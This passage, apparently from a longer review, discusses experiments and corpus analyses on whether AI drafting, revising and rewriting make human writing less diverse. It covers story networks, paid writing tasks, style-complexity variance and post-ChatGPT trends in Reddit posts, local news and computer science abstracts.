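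The results for creativity are less certain. Stories with human revisers had the lowest average rating (4.54) and stories with human reviewers the highest (5.33). The researchers conclude that human revision reduces creativity somewhat and human planning does not. But the ratings did not differ significantly between any of the four roles, or between any of them and the all-AI stories. With so few chains, the study could also have missed a reduction from human planning. The diversity results are much stronger, and rerunning the all-AI chains with more randomness did not make their stories as diverse as people's.

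Human drafting may have preserved less diversity here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment because AI gave these writers a whole plan instead of a few words, and then revised their drafts.

### Stories passed around a network

People don't always add more variety than AI does. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 879 people and GPT-4o pass stories around five-by-five grids. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or a new run of the model at each position picked a story from a neighboring position and elaborated on it. Every grid started with the same story, in which John can't find his door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside.

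The AI-only network had the highest average diversity (0.880), followed by the mixed network (0.860) and the human-only network (0.823). But diversity in the AI-only network fell by 0.034 between the first five rounds and the last five, as its stories converged on dreams and outer space. Diversity in the mixed network rose by 0.098, making it the most diverse of the three by the end. Readers still rated the mixed network's stories as much less creative than the AI-only ones (2.33 against 3.57 out of 5).

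The low diversity of the human-only network probably comes from the task. Everyone inherited the same story, and people tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o often dropped them. The diversity score also compared words rather than meanings, so two stories that both mention John and his keys would score as similar even if their plots differed. In most of the other experiments, people started from a question or a topic and had no shared story to preserve.

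The mixed network's final lead is easier to reconcile with the other results. Nguyen and colleagues' formula shows that a group with two different kinds of text can be more varied than a group with only one. Some of the mixed network's variety could come from contrasts between stories about keys and stories about the cosmos, and some could come from blends, since many of its stories fell between the other two networks' stories on a map of meanings.

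Judging by the number of contributions, there was only one network of each type. Stories in a network descend from earlier ones, so one popular early story could have affected everything after it. The experiment would need several networks of each type to show that mixing reliably leads to the most diversity.

In the six-step chains, people dropped plot elements and AI kept them, but in the networks the reverse happened. The instructions may explain the difference. Shiiku and colleagues asked for elaboration in the networks, which encourages people to keep what is there, while revisers in the chains were given a review to respond to and asked to add their own creativity. If so, having a person work on the text last helps only when they are willing to change it substantially.

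### First drafts and polishing

Outside such experiments, one person usually works on a text from start to finish, and an important choice is whether that person or the AI writes the first draft. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared these two options in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*. They asked 379 people to write an essay or a story of 200–250 words. Each person could write alone for $3 or write with ChatGPT for a payment set at random between $1.50 and $4.50.

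People were also randomly assigned the kind of help they were offered. For 196 people, ChatGPT would write the first draft, which they could edit or ask it to change. The other 183 would write their own draft and could send passages to ChatGPT for polishing. In this group, ChatGPT had a hidden instruction not to write anything new.

Essays that started as ChatGPT drafts were significantly less diverse in meaning than both unaided and polished essays (p < 0.001). The pattern was similar but weaker for stories. Stories drafted by ChatGPT were less diverse than unaided stories on both of the study's measures (p = 0.021 and 0.043), but less diverse than polished stories on only one. The researchers reported no significant loss of diversity from polishing.

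People were most willing to pay for the kind of help that reduced diversity. On average, they would give up about $0.85 of their $3 to get a draft from ChatGPT, but only $0.10 to have it polish their own. For stories alone, the figures were $1.24 and $0.06. However, people who started from ChatGPT's drafts felt less ownership of the result, and those writing essays also enjoyed the process less.

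The payments were random, but people chose whether to accept the help. Those who let ChatGPT write the draft may have been less confident or less interested in the topic, and might have written more conventional texts anyway. Li and colleagues adjusted for confidence and other differences in most of their analyses, but not the one on diversity.

In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment on money and happiness, heavy users of the chatbot produced essays that were more often neutral and more alike. Most of them said the chatbot had written at least 40% of their text. Heavy users did not report struggling less to write the essay than people without AI did.

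When AI writes the draft, it can also determine what the text discusses. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program classified as human and one that it classified as AI-written. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human reviews were 58% more likely to criticize a lack of clarity. The comparison doesn't show whether the AI reviews were more similar to each other than the human ones were, but if many reviewers let AI write for them, papers could face different standards.

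### What a rewrite changes

Polishing did little measurable harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, but people chose which passages to send to the AI, and the measures compared meaning rather than style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to style when AI rewrites a whole text. The paper, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers more than 880,000 texts in total.

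The rewriting experiment used 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote each one with neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers then gave every text a complexity score, the average of five features. Four measure vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words, and the fifth measures how far apart grammatically linked words are. If the scores vary less after rewriting, the texts have become more uniform in complexity.

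They report that rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21–50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11–29%. The largest reduction came from Llama rephrasing the stories, which cut the variance from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Ten of the 12 comparisons in the main results showed a significant reduction. When Gemini rephrased the stories, the reduction could have been due to chance. When Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, though this wasn't quite significant (p = 0.066).

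The rewrites mostly kept the original content. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between a text and its rewrite was above 0.95. Some encoders give high scores to almost any two texts, but four of the paper's authors also compared 20 stories with their rewrites and nearly always found only minor differences. The voice could still change a great deal. In one example, a character tied to a chair can still twist from side to side, which GPT-3.5's academic version rewrites as "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

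As with Inoshita and colleagues' essay scores, the spread of complexity scores doesn't show how alike the texts themselves are.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits. They trained programs to predict traits such as personality and political party from the original texts, then ran the programs on the rewrites. Accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell most for age group, from 0.351 to 0.260, where random guessing would score 0.244. The programs also predicted more often from the rewrites that a writer was older or a Democrat.

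Some of these errors may occur because AI shifted everyone's writing in the same direction. If AI makes all authors sound older, a program trained on the originals will misjudge some authors' ages even if younger and older authors still write differently. Training programs on the rewrites would show how much of the information was lost.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI revisions with people's own. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on each draft. They gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

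The students' revisions were small and moved the essays' meanings in various directions. All three models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, toward a part of the map with no human essays. When the models were asked for a general revision, their versions had 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. Students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

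The essays moved in a common direction even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, and some of their conclusions changed. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In Claude's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reasoning, and America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

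But the instructions explain some of the change. The expert comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Without the comments, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays' meanings only about a third as far as with them. The prompt for the paper's "minimal" edits was actually to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. On one measure, without comments in either case, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits shifted essays by 0.051 and its "minimal" rewrites by 0.240. A plain request for corrections therefore seems much safer than a request for a rewrite, although it isn't harmless.

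As with slanted suggestions, shifting essays in a common direction makes them more alike only if those furthest from the destination move the most. The maps suggest this happened, but the reported sizes of the shifts don't measure it.

### Public writing since ChatGPT's release

If rewriting makes style more uniform, public writing should have become more uniform as people adopted AI. Sourati and colleagues looked for this in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end a year earlier. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of the complexity features and fitted this model:

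variance = a + b × month + c × (1 after ChatGPT's launch, 0 before) + d × months since launch

Here b is the trend before the launch, c is any sudden jump at the launch, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. d was negative in all three collections, so variance fell relative to the earlier trend. The evidence was strong for the stories and abstracts (p < 0.001) but borderline for the news articles (p = 0.049).

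The researchers also used a detection program called Binoculars to estimate the share of texts each month that were AI-written. They then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether past AI use helps to predict variance better than past variance alone does. The improvement was statistically significant for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the stories (p = 0.002), but not for the news articles (p = 0.114).

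Despite its name, this test shows prediction, not causation. Anything else that changed with AI use, such as who was posting or what they wrote about, could produce the same result. The test for stories also used 20 months of past values of both AI use and variance, which is a lot to estimate from less than seven years of monthly data. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance.

The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT could explain only the faster loss of diversity afterwards. Variance in the news articles dropped suddenly at the launch, probably before many local reporters could have adopted the tool, which suggests that something else changed on the site. Binoculars is best at detecting text that is mostly AI-written, so it may miss drafts that people wrote and then had AI polish, which is the use that the rewriting experiment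 simulated.
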